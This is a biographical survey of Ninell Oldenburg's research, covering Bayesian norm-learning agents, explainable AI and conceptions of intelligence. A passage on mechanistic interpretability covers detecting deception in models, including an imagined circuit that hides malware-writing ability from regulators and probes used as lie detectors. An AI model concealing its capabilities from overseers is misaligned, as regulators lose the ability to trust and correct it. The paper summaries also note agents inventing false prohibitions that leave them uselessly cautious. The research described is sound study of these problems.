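# Ninell Oldenburg: career and research, from norm-learning agents to the study of AI safety

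## Training, first jobs and the PIBBSS fellowship (2017 to 2023)

Ninell Oldenburg is a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of AI, supervised by the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard. She is known mainly for a computer model of how newcomers learn a group's unwritten rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that infer a population's social norms by watching its members. Her current research is philosophical. On her home page, she asks why people's views of the risks from AI differ so drastically, and how words such as "intelligence" shape their accounts of AI.

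### Norms, alignment and AI safety

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. No law obliges customers in a bakery to wait their turn, yet nearly all of them do, and they object when somebody pushes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, accounts that equate norms with recurrent patterns of behaviour, or that look only at beliefs and expectations, explain conformity at best partially. Theorists also disagree about why norms exist. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow have treated them as efficient means to social welfare, while the philosopher David Lewis and others have treated them as equilibria of games, patterns from which nobody gains by departing alone. For example, each driver benefits from driving on the right as long as the others do.

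AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend or would endorse. Much of this work now consists of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a usable chatbot. CoRe Safe AI, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives fine-tuning as its example of how concrete the concept of alignment has become. Norms matter to alignment because a system should respect more than its owner's wishes. A household robot sent out for bread, for example, should queue for it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore propose using norms to align machines with the interests of society while the machines still mainly serve their users.

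AI safety is the wider research field, and the community around it, that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. CoRe Safe AI describes the field's early work as either practical, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, or theoretical, trying to anticipate systems that nobody had yet built. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects* emphasizes "high-consequence, societal-scale risks". The gravest of these is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers disagree sharply about how seriously to take it, and Oldenburg has since come to study that disagreement.

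### Language technology, 2017 to 2022

The main source for Oldenburg's early career is her CV, which she last updated on 30 September 2024. In it she lists dates, supervisors and sums of money, but describes each job in only a line or so.

Oldenburg's first listed experience related to AI is a software engineering internship at the German Research Center for AI in Berlin, from May to August 2017. Under Kinga Schumacher, she worked on a "multi-modal" scheduling app. In computing, "multi-modal" normally means that a program handles more than one channel of communication, such as speech together with touch or text. Oldenburg does not specify which channels the app used.

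In the same year she began a bachelor's degree in computational linguistics at the University of Potsdam and the University of Trento, which she finished in 2020. Computational linguists write programs that process human language, and they also use mathematical methods to study how language works. Oldenburg focused on the more theoretical side, specifically the theory of computer science and formal semantics. Theoretical computer science studies what a machine can compute and how much time or memory that takes. Formal semantics represents the meaning of sentences in logic, so that "every student passed" becomes a statement about all individuals: for any *x*, if *x* is a student, then *x* passed. The norms in her later model are rules in the same kind of logic. In 2019 she received a travel grant for the European Summer School in Logic, Language and Information.

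From September 2019 to February 2020, while still an undergraduate, she worked as a research assistant at the University of Dramatic Art in Berlin on computer-aided pronunciation training. Such software records a learner, compares the recording with a model of how the words should sound, and points out the differences. A drama school can use it to train actors' speech. Her supervisors were Andree Gubisch of the drama school and David Schlangen, a professor at Potsdam. Oldenburg calls the system "end-to-end" but doesn't say whether she means that the project covered the whole path from microphone to feedback or that a single trained model did all the processing.

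After graduating, she worked in Hamburg from August 2020 to August 2021 as an associate linguist on Google's voice assistant, employed through the staffing company Adecco. She worked on natural language understanding and generation. The understanding component of a voice assistant turns a request such as "wake me at seven", however the user words it, into a structured request, roughly *set alarm, time 07:00*. The generation component turns the result into a natural-sounding sentence in the user's language. Linguists on such products typically write and check examples, label data and correct rules, though Oldenburg does not list her own duties.

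She returned to university in 2021 for a master's degree in IT and Cognition, which she completed in 2023 at the University of Copenhagen and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Cognitive science studies perception, reasoning and language as information processing, drawing on psychology, linguistics and computer science. She focused on machine learning, in which programs improve by training on data, and on the ethics of AI.

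During the first part of the degree, from October 2021 to December 2022, she was also a research assistant at the IT University of Copenhagen, working with Barbara Plank, a professor of language technology who also held a post at LMU Munich. Their project concerned bias in language systems, which can pick up unwelcome patterns from the human-written text they learn from. For example, a program that has to decide whom a pronoun refers to may connect "she" with the nurse and "he" with the doctor when nothing in the sentence supports it. Oldenburg worked on a meta-study, a survey of the many attempts to measure and reduce such effects. By September 2024 she listed no publication from it. It was her first recorded work on how a research community operates, and in her doctoral research she later put similar questions to the people who study AI risk.

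Oldenburg, an affiliate of the MINT Lab research group, writes in her profile there that cognitive science, computer science and computational linguistics still inspire her and influence how she thinks about AI.

### Grants and the post at MIT

In 2022 Oldenburg received $17,500 from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The grant paid for an AI reading group in Berkeley, California, and for her own study of AI. In 2023 she declined a $9,000 fellowship in European technology policy from Training for Good.

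From February to June 2023, Oldenburg was a visiting graduate research assistant at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a post she lists as "Cambridge, US / Remote". She describes the work as Bayesian multi-agent modelling for learning norms in symbolic form. This is the first mention in her record of the project behind the 2024 paper. Her supervisors were Nora Hollenstein of the University of Copenhagen and Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT.

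Tan Zhi-Xuan, who goes by Xuan and uses the pronouns they or she, was then a doctoral student and completed the doctorate in 2025, according to NUS Computing's *TAN Zhi Xuan*. Zhi-Xuan is now an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS), with a joint appointment at the Institute of High Performance Computing of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. They also run a laboratory for what they call cooperative intelligence. The university's article on this research, *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), argues that most current systems follow instructions, which it distinguishes from cooperating.

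To cooperate with people, a machine has to work out what they are after, and Zhi-Xuan's approach to this is inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and looks for actions that will reach it. Inverse planning starts from the actions. The program assumes that the person it observes is acting more or less sensibly towards some goal, works out how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, and adjusts its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

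P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the belief held beforehand, and the sign ∝ means "proportional to". For example, a kitchen robot might consider it equally likely that its owner wants pancakes or an omelette. The owner then reaches for the flour. If people making pancakes do this at that moment 80 per cent of the time, and people making omelettes 10 per cent of the time, the robot should now put the probability of pancakes at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89 per cent. It can fetch the milk without waiting for an order. Oldenburg's project used the same style of reasoning to infer, among other things, which candidate norms a group follows.

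### The 2023 PIBBSS fellowship

The project continued over the summer at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an initiative that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Ammann, in *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, describes herself as its co-founder and former leader. Its premise is that people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, for example in ant colonies or legal systems, know things that can help make AI safe. The first call, for the summer of 2022, invited cognitive scientists, linguists, ecologists, legal theorists and others. According to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, that first group had 20 fellows. PIBBSS again named linguistics when it advertised the second round, with a deadline of 5 February 2023, so Oldenburg's training fell well within what the organisers were looking for. Open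 Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a grant of $239,000 for a PIBBSS summer fellowship.

Nora and Dusan ran the 2023 round and described it in a retrospective. They accepted 18 fellows and paired them with 11 mentors from alignment research. Most mentors had one fellow, some had two, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor because the organisers trusted them to manage alone. The programme opened in mid-June with a retreat of four or five days. For the first half, the fellows worked from home and attended reading groups on the main problems of AI risk. They then spent six weeks together in Prague, a residency that was new that year, with a shared office and accommodation provided.

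The project reports were also new. Each fellow wrote one at the start, one in the middle and one at the end, setting out the research goal, the plan and the progress so far. The reports had to include a "theory of change", which explains how the work would eventually reduce risk, and a "pre-mortem", in which the writer imagines that the project has failed and asks what went wrong. The organisers thought the reports had improved both the amount and the quality of the research. They cited comments from a participant survey, but had no comparison group. The programme closed in mid-September with a second retreat and an online symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

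Oldenburg was at an earlier stage than most of the other fellows. Nora and Dusan write that the typical fellow was a late-stage doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, or had equivalent experience, and that average research experience had risen by about three years since 2022. Oldenburg was finishing a master's degree and did not begin her doctorate until 2024. Her only research experience was the assistantships in Berlin and Copenhagen and the months with Zhi-Xuan. Her topic was also slightly unusual, since most fellows studied intelligence in natural or biological systems and she chose a social one. According to her CV, the fellowship was worth $10,000.

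The retrospective lists her project as "Learning and sustaining norms in normative equilibria". The organisers' summary does not name her mentor, but Zhi-Xuan includes her in a list of PIBBSS fellows they mentored between 2022 and 2024, and says they also advise the organisation. The fellowship thus continued her collaboration with Zhi-Xuan, the senior partner, on a question the two had already been working on for four months.

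PIBBSS is now called PrincInt, short for Principles of Intelligence, though the fellowship keeps the old name. In January 2024 the organisation began hosting full-time research affiliates, and that summer it moved the fellowship to London and extended the residency to three months. For 2026 it advertised a London fellowship at $4,000 a month plus help with housing, and two-year postdoctoral positions in the mathematics of AI safety, run jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto. PIBBSS (2026) also announced a first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and counts more than 73 alumni. It still mainly seeks doctoral and postdoctoral researchers but encourages anyone with comparable experience to apply.

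Oldenburg gave the first talk of the symposium's second day, on 20 September 2023. PIBBSS (2023) listed it as "Agent, behave! Learning and sustaining social norms as normative equilibria" and gave each fellow half an hour, including questions. The organisers planned to record most of the talks for YouTube but later said they lacked permission to post some, and it is unclear from what they published whether they recorded hers. The written version came out in May 2024 in the proceedings of AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

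## The norm-learning paper with Tan Zhi-Xuan (2023 to 2024)

Members of a group share social norms even though usually nobody issues them and each newcomer learns them individually from whoever is around. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan treat this as a paradox that any useful model of norm learning has to address. The PIBBSS fellowship funded part of their work on it.

Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan have every agent assume that the others follow a common set of rules, without knowing in advance what those rules are. Each agent then infers the rules by watching what others do and what they avoid. Behaviour that goes against an individual's own interest is especially informative. If several hungry villagers walk around apples on their neighbours' land, a single rule against taking neighbours' apples explains all of the detours. A newcomer that has inferred the rule starts to comply, and its own detours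 become evidence for later arrivals.

### The game and its norms

The setting is a Markov game, a standard model of several agents acting over time. The game's state includes the positions of all agents and apples and the amount of dirt in a river. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the actions the agents choose. Each agent has a reward function, which scores every step according to that agent's own desires.

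Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan adapted their world from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test environments. Agents gain reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. Growth slows as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Each agent has a marked territory that others can physically enter, and each looks like a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian". The environment allows for norms about property, conservation, the division of labour and compensation for those who clean.

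Adding norms makes this what Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan call a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm is a function, ν, that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied with the norm and 1 if it has violated it. For every candidate norm, each agent stores the probability that the whole group complies with it at or above a set rate, and this probability is the agent's "belief" in the norm.

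Prohibitions and obligations are both rules in first-order logic, the kind of logic Oldenburg had met in formal semantics. A prohibition rules out an action that leads to a certain result. For example, agent *m* may not move to cell *c* if the cell holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory:

Move(m, c) is forbidden if Apple(c) and Foreign(c)

An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once more than 30 per cent of the river is dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

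Knowing a norm does not make an agent obey it, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract the expected cost of violations from the agent's ordinary reward:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × ν(h)

The sum runs over all candidate norms. P(ν) is the agent's current belief in the norm, C(ν) is the penalty it attaches to a violation, and ν(h) is 1 if its history *h* now contains a violation. In the experiments, an apple was worth 1, each action carried a penalty of 0.01, and breaking a prohibition carried a penalty of 1. If an agent is 60 per cent sure that the rule against taking neighbours' apples exists, taking one is worth 1 − 0.01 − 0.60 = 0.39, so the formula favours taking it. An agent that is certain of the rule would expect −0.01 and leave the apple alone.

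In practice, the agents used one of two shortcuts instead of weighing every norm by its probability. With thresholding, an agent ignores a norm until its belief in that norm reaches 0.95, and from then on obeys it fully. With sampling, an agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. Sampling makes agents try norms they are unsure of, which matters in the later experiments.

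Obligations complicate planning because they stretch over many steps, so the agents switch between two modes. Normally, an agent collects apples while respecting the prohibitions and ignores obligations that might arise later. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops pursuing apples and looks for the most efficient way to fulfil the obligation, still respecting the prohibitions. It receives a reward of 1 for success. If several obligations arise, it fulfils them in the order they arose. In both modes, it plans by simulating possible futures up to 20 steps ahead.

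### One belief update

An agent learns norms by Bayes' rule, just as the kitchen robot in the earlier example learned goals. It uses its own planner to judge how probable the others' actions would be under a given norm. It works out how valuable each available action would be to the other agents if the norm held, and assumes that they choose more valuable actions more often. Violating the norm lowers an action's value, so the agent treats violations as less likely. The agent also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. This is often false, since the others may be learning too, but it means the agent doesn't have to infer what each of them believes.

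With 68 candidate norms, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets of norms, far too many to compare. So the agent updates its belief in each norm separately, as though that norm were the only one in force. Statisticians call this simplification a mean-field approximation.

Here is one such update with invented numbers. A newcomer gives the rule about neighbours' apples a prior probability of 0.05. Each time a villager passes such an apple without taking it, that behaviour is 1.8 times as likely if the rule holds as if it does not. The odds in favour of the rule start at 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and each observation multiplies them by 1.8. After five observations the odds are close to 1, so the belief is about 0.50. After ten, the belief is 0.949, just below the threshold of 0.95. The eleventh raises it to 0.97, and the newcomer starts to obey. If a villager then took an apple, and this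 was half as likely under the rule as without it, the belief would drop to 0.94 and the newcomer would stop obeying.

### What the four experiments found

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran 13 simulations for each condition, a number they chose as sufficient to detect a large effect.

The first experiment tested passive learning. Three experienced agents, one in each role, were certain of five norms and practised them for 300 steps while a newcomer watched. The newcomer began with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 candidate norms. By the end, its recall, meaning the share of active norms in which its belief had reached 0.95, averaged 0.83.

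The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, where average belief stayed near 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that people do not reason this way about demanding obligations, and that a better learner would distinguish a failed attempt to follow a norm from the absence of one.

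Precision, the share of accepted norms that were real, was 0.32. The two averages imply that the newcomer ended up with roughly thirteen norms, about nine of them false. Precision had been 0.47 after a quarter of the episode, so further observation added false norms along with true ones. When the experienced agents practised a single norm, precision was 0.06, but the number of false norms was again around nine, so it changed little with the number of real ones.

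Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected individual runs and give two main reasons for this over-learning. First, some false norms described how the world happened to work. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved about while it was more than 55 per cent dirty, and newcomers inferred a ban on doing so. The paper calls such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Second, other false norms overlapped with true ones. The list contained separate duties to clean at 30 per cent dirt, at 35 per cent and so on up to 60, and a cleaner who follows the first will often appear to follow the rest. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could notice that the first duty already accounts for the cleaning, which makes the others unnecessary. The mean-field shortcut prevents this because it treats each norm in isolation.

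Too much caution may be acceptable in a newly arrived robot that must not offend, but some of the false rules forbid an agent from moving at all. A household robot that followed nine invented prohibitions might be useless, even if it was polite.

The second experiment compared social outcomes with all five norms in force and with none. With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising throughout the episode and few apple fields dried up. Without them, fields dried up quickly and total reward did not show the same steady rise. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties, since a cleaner river let more apples grow. Bans on picking apples in sparse areas had little effect, perhaps because the apples saved for later were roughly offset by those not eaten at the time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had chosen the five norms to suit this world, so the experiment tested the value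 of good norms. The fourth experiment addresses whether agents can find good norms by themselves.

The third experiment began with six agents, two in each role, three of which knew the norms. Whenever an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a "child" with the same role and almost no belief in any norm replaced it. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Agents did not reliably pass on obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as the first newcomer had taken to learn most of its norms, and the population eventually forgot them all.

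Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan had not expected this. They attribute it partly to how few agents demonstrate an obligation. Everybody demonstrates a prohibition all the time, but only cleaners demonstrate the cleaner's duty, so a child in that role has one parent to learn from. They also suspect that the sampling shortcut contributed. Agents redrew their norms every 10 steps, but an obligation can take 20 steps or more to fulfil. If the duty dropped out of a draw halfway through, the agent abandoned the job, and any child watching saw a cleaner who did not clean. If so, the forgetting has more to do with how these agents handle uncertainty than with obligations in general. Having agents finish what they started would test this, but the paper does not include that variant.

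In the last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed the experienced agents. Three learners, one per role, started with a belief of 0.05 in each of 68 candidate rules, so each would try out three or four random rules at a time. When the others saw an agent complying with a rule, they raised their own belief in it and became more likely to try it too. The groups converged on shared norms this way within 300 steps.

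To show this, Oldenburg and Tan tracked two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents believe a norm at 0.99 and the third at 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.66, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together, is 0.21. A late, sharp rise in the geometric mean therefore indicates that the last doubtful agent has come to believe the norm. But the published curves cover only the five leading norms among those whose final belief reached 0.95, so they show successful convergence but not how often candidate norms failed.

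Many of the norms that emerged were useless. The most common included a rule against moving when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty and a slightly less common one against moving while facing east. A sensible norm, that egalitarians should clean the river, was as common as the first of these. The appendix gives their frequency as "0.61%", but the figures match fractions of 13 runs, so each probably emerged in eight of the 13. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call the useless rules "silly" norms, a term they take from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield. They attribute these norms to each agent's built-in penalty for breaking any rule it believes in, which leads it to help sustain even pointless rules.

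Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) addressed this weakness in an early extension, *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*. They adapted the model to a clinic for patients with vertigo and let agents check candidate norms in practice before trusting them. The agents learned two real clinic protocols, mixed in with six decoys per run, and did not come to believe strongly in the decoys. But the simulation also rewarded agents for following the two protocols and penalised them for violations, while the agents in the apple world had no external signal of which norms were right.

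### The comparison with model-free learning

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's boldest claim is that their agents need "orders of magnitude" less experience than model-free learners. A model-free agent has no internal model of how its world works, and gradually adjusts its behavior based on the rewards its actions bring. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare their 300 steps with the "millions of steps" that such approaches require, citing two DeepMind studies.

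In the first, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), Köster, McKee and colleagues placed 24 agents in a field of coloured berries. The berries ripened faster if the group planted mostly one colour, but the agents preferred different colours. Nobody told them the rules. Most runs lasted 10 million steps, about 33,000 times as long as Oldenburg's episodes, but Köster and colleagues describe that length as arbitrary, so it does not measure how much experience the agents needed.

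The second study comes closer to norm learning. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used a similar berry game with 16 agents, which saw their surroundings only as small colour images. Each agent learned from a public record of earlier punishments to predict which behaviour the group would punish, and received a bonus for punishing in line with that prediction. The researchers stopped training the predictor after 50 million steps and found stable planting patterns after 200 million.

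The gap is real, but the agents had different tasks. The DeepMind agents had to learn how to get around and find food, and then form a convention where none existed. Oldenburg's newcomer joined a group that already agreed. It had a reasonably accurate model of its world, a list of 68 candidate rules that included the five correct ones, and a built-in motive to comply. The fourth experiment is a fairer comparison because its group also started without norms, but those agents still chose from a ready-made list.

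Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not run a model-free learner in their own apple world, so their results cannot show how much of the reduction in experience comes from Bayesian inference and how much from the knowledge they supplied. They acknowledge that their agents need less experience but more computation at each step, because they plan ahead and evaluate what others would do under each candidate norm. The experiments do show that, with enough prior knowledge, an agent can learn a group's rules from a few hundred steps of observation. That is the more useful finding for a robot entering a home or a hospital, where millions of mistakes would be unacceptable. The hard part is then writing a list of candidate norms that includes the right ones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could help by proposing likely norms or translating written ones into logic.

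### Sanctions and later work

None of the four experiments included punishment, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan regard its absence as perhaps the most important difference from earlier work. They separate how an agent learns the norms from why it obeys them, two questions usually linked through sanctions. Their experiments concern the first question. They argue that the second matters less for machines because designers can often build in the motivation to comply.

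That argument holds for a single robot whose makers want it to behave. It is weaker for a society of agents from many makers, some of whom may want their agents to cheat. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions are important wherever nobody controls the agents' motives, and their framework could include them. A reprimand would count both as evidence that a norm exists and as a reason to follow it, and researchers could vary the two effects separately to measure what each contributes.

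Two studies from late 2026 cite the paper. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, mention it among models that use simplifying assumptions to make joint planning manageable. They taught 1,348 people procedures for sharing a virtual car park and then paired them up. When partners had learned different procedures and could not talk, they often simplified the procedures or lost them. Letting partners confer once, halfway through, helped considerably to preserve the complex procedures. Oldenburg's agents also lost their more complicated norms across generations, and they had no way to talk to each other.

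The other study, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests norm learning in current language models. It puts a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café or shop, with an arbitrary hidden norm, such as an odd way of queueing. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, while a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. In later trials, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation 55.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, but 90.7 per cent when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm. Model-free learners trained for a million steps on each norm reached at most 12.7 per cent. All the learners faced the same tasks, and the result supports Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's view that model-free methods learn norms slowly.

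The language models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty, and dropped it only after being penalised itself. Oldenburg's Bayesian agents use compliant behaviour as their main evidence, and under their update rule each of those 173 moves should have counted against the false rule. However, Li and colleagues did not run these agents in NormGym, and the agents could learn its norms only if those norms were already on their list of candidates.

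## Doctoral work on explanation and intelligence (2024 to 2025)

Oldenburg began her doctorate in 2024, the year the norm paper came out. Her supervisor, Søgaard, works in the philosophy and computer science departments at Copenhagen. She is also affiliated with the MINT Lab. She has written mostly about the concepts AI researchers use, such as "explanation" and "intelligence". Søgaard co-authored five of the six papers she lists for 2025.

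Besides her questions about risk and the word "intelligence", Oldenburg asks on her home page how people "construct visions of AI capabilities". She hopes the answers will show what drives researchers to do the work they do.

Both strands of the doctorate already appear in Oldenburg's 2024 CV. That year she spoke about explainability at the conference of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. She also gave a talk, "The Completeness Problem: Beyond Human Metrics in Assessing Cognitive Systems", with Ruchira Dhar of Copenhagen's computer science department, who later co-wrote four of the six papers.

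### What a short explanation leaves out

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. A complete account of what a large model computed would be as hard to follow as the model itself, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Oldenburg and Søgaard address this choice in "Navigating the Informativeness-Compression Trade-Off in XAI", published in the journal *AI & Ethics*. Her 2024 conference talk had almost the same title. A bibliographic entry for Oldenburg dates the article to October 2025 and lists a correction from the same month.

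To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a bank's model refuses 90 per cent of applicants who have missed a card payment and 90 per cent of those who have missed a rent payment. "The model turns down people who have missed payments" is short and leaves out nothing important. If the model refused only 10 per cent of those who had missed a rent payment, the same sentence would mislead them about their chances.

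People seem to be sensitive to this kind of loss. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, report two experiments in which people's ratings of shorter and longer causal claims depended on how much information the shorter claim lost. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) reports a test of language models on science questions in English and Persian, with limits on the length of the models' explanations. Much shorter explanations often preserved accuracy, while extreme compression reduced it. But an explanation that leads a language model to the right answer may still be useless to a patient.

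How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends on who will read it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), lead author Dhar and co-authors including Brandl, Oldenburg and Søgaard object that most XAI researchers develop or classify techniques but give little guidance on using them in a particular setting. They propose that designers first ask who needs an explanation, then what that person needs explained, and finally how to deliver it.

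A doctor or a patient might read an explanation of a system that detects early signs of disease. The doctor might want to know which features influenced the result, or how often the system raises false alarms. Dhar and colleagues also consider developers, who want to debug a model, and auditors, who check it for fairness and legal compliance. They recommend tracing a network's internal circuits only for developers. Counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have altered the outcome, suit doctors, auditors and patients. For example, a bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed two rent payments.

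They treat these choices as ethical too, since a customer who receives only one vague sentence has little basis for contesting a decision. They demonstrate their method on an imagined case and do not test it with users. The method is a sensible checklist, but it is still unclear whether it leads to better decisions. According to Oldenburg's publication list, the paper appeared at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Madrid.

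### Philosophy and the insides of neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network by finding the internal mechanisms that produce its outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams (lead author), Oldenburg and seven colleagues argue that the field would progress faster with philosophers as regular partners. They base their case on three open problems.

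One question is how to divide a network into meaningful parts. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler components. Depending on the settings, the same network yields a few broad components or many narrow ones. Williams and colleagues question whether a single true set exists, although researchers often take this variation as a sign that they have yet to find it. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control it or to understand how it generalises.

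The word "feature" is also a problem because it can mean either a pattern inside the network or the thing that pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of the representation and the thing represented its content. Distinguishing the two lets researchers ask separately what a model represents and where in the network it does so.

The last problem is detecting deception. Deception, on a standard philosophical definition, means intentionally causing a false belief, so a detector would have to find something like an intention inside the model. Even then, developers would have to decide which deceptions matter. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits. One hides from regulators that a model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends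 them to emergency care. A method that looked only for concealed information might flag all three, although Williams and colleagues would remove only the first.

Their best evidence that philosophers can help comes from work on lie detection. Early studies used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell whether a statement was true. Some researchers described the result as the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly, and argued that an internal state is a belief only if the system uses it to guide behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and altered the internal states to see whether the model's outputs changed.

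The philosophers clearly influenced later experiments in this case. But Levinstein had also tried to replicate the original studies, so the example is better evidence for the value of technically skilled philosophers than for the value of philosophy in general. Williams and colleagues largely accept this and ask philosophers to learn the technical side. Their argument that philosophers see the larger picture because they don't have to build anything is less convincing, since not building anything can also leave philosophers poorly informed.

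Oldenburg lists the paper as under review. A revised version, which cites work from 2026, mentions that a position-paper track at an unnamed machine learning venue is hosting it.

### Two conceptions of intelligence

Oldenburg is the lead author of the most ambitious of these papers, a preprint from November 2025. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers often look at the same results and draw opposite conclusions because they hold different, mostly unstated, views of what intelligence is. Intelligence realism is the view that it is one universal capacity on which all systems can be compared. Intelligence pluralism is the view that there are many context-bound capacities, which no single measure can rank. Each view makes three claims:

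| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One computational process, which different systems approximate | Many processes with no common measure |
| How can scientists study it? | They can discover the universal process | They can understand each process only in its own environment |
| Can they rank systems? | Yes, by how closely each approximates the universal process | No, because there is no universal standard |

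Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum, and a researcher can take different positions on different questions. For example, someone might believe in a single underlying process but test abilities separately because nobody has yet found a good universal test.

Their clearest example of realism is a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across many environments:

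Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here *V* is how well agent π does in environment μ, and *w* is the weight given to that environment. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at cooking, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If chess has a weight of 0.7 and cooking 0.3, A wins by 0.72 to 0.53. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 0.57 to 0.48. A realist has to believe that some choice of weights is correct, or at least better than the others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. A pluralist doubts that any choice could make skill at chess and skill at cooking amounts of the same thing.

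### Ants and octopuses

Desert ants find their way home across nearly featureless ground by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. This strategy would work badly in a forest, where obstacles block the way and landmarks are available. Pluralists conclude that there is either no best way to navigate or only a best way for a given setting.

Realists reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists respond that "path planning" is a category human observers impose on the ants, and that each animal faces a different problem because its body and environment are different.

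The realist has the stronger argument here. An ant that misjudges its route may not get home, which matters to the ant however people describe the problem. Realism also allows the best strategy to vary with the circumstances. Oldenburg and colleagues say that, on the realist view, different systems may be optimal under different resource limits. The pluralist could still argue that there is no fair way to combine performance in deserts and forests into a single score, which is a stronger objection than the ant's navigation alone.

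The octopus argument concerns where intelligence is located. Much of an octopus's neural processing takes place in its arms, which act partly on their own. Pluralists argue that realists must either deny that this processing is part of the animal's intelligence or give up the idea that intelligence reduces to a central algorithm. Realists answer that a single computation can be spread over many places. Pluralists object that this answer ignores the body and so assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence exists apart from its physical form.

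Distributed processing doesn't rule out a universal algorithm either, since a company can run one search algorithm on thousands of computers. The pluralist's objection also applies to the pluralist, because claiming that an octopus's body is part of what its intelligence *is* assumes the opposite answer.

### When everything is intelligent

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism creates a problem for the word "intelligence". If any strategy that helps an organism survive in its environment is intelligent, then nearly every living species is intelligent, and the term "loses discriminatory power". They suggest that pluralists instead judge properties such as efficiency, innovativeness and danger to other agents, relative to particular agents and environments.

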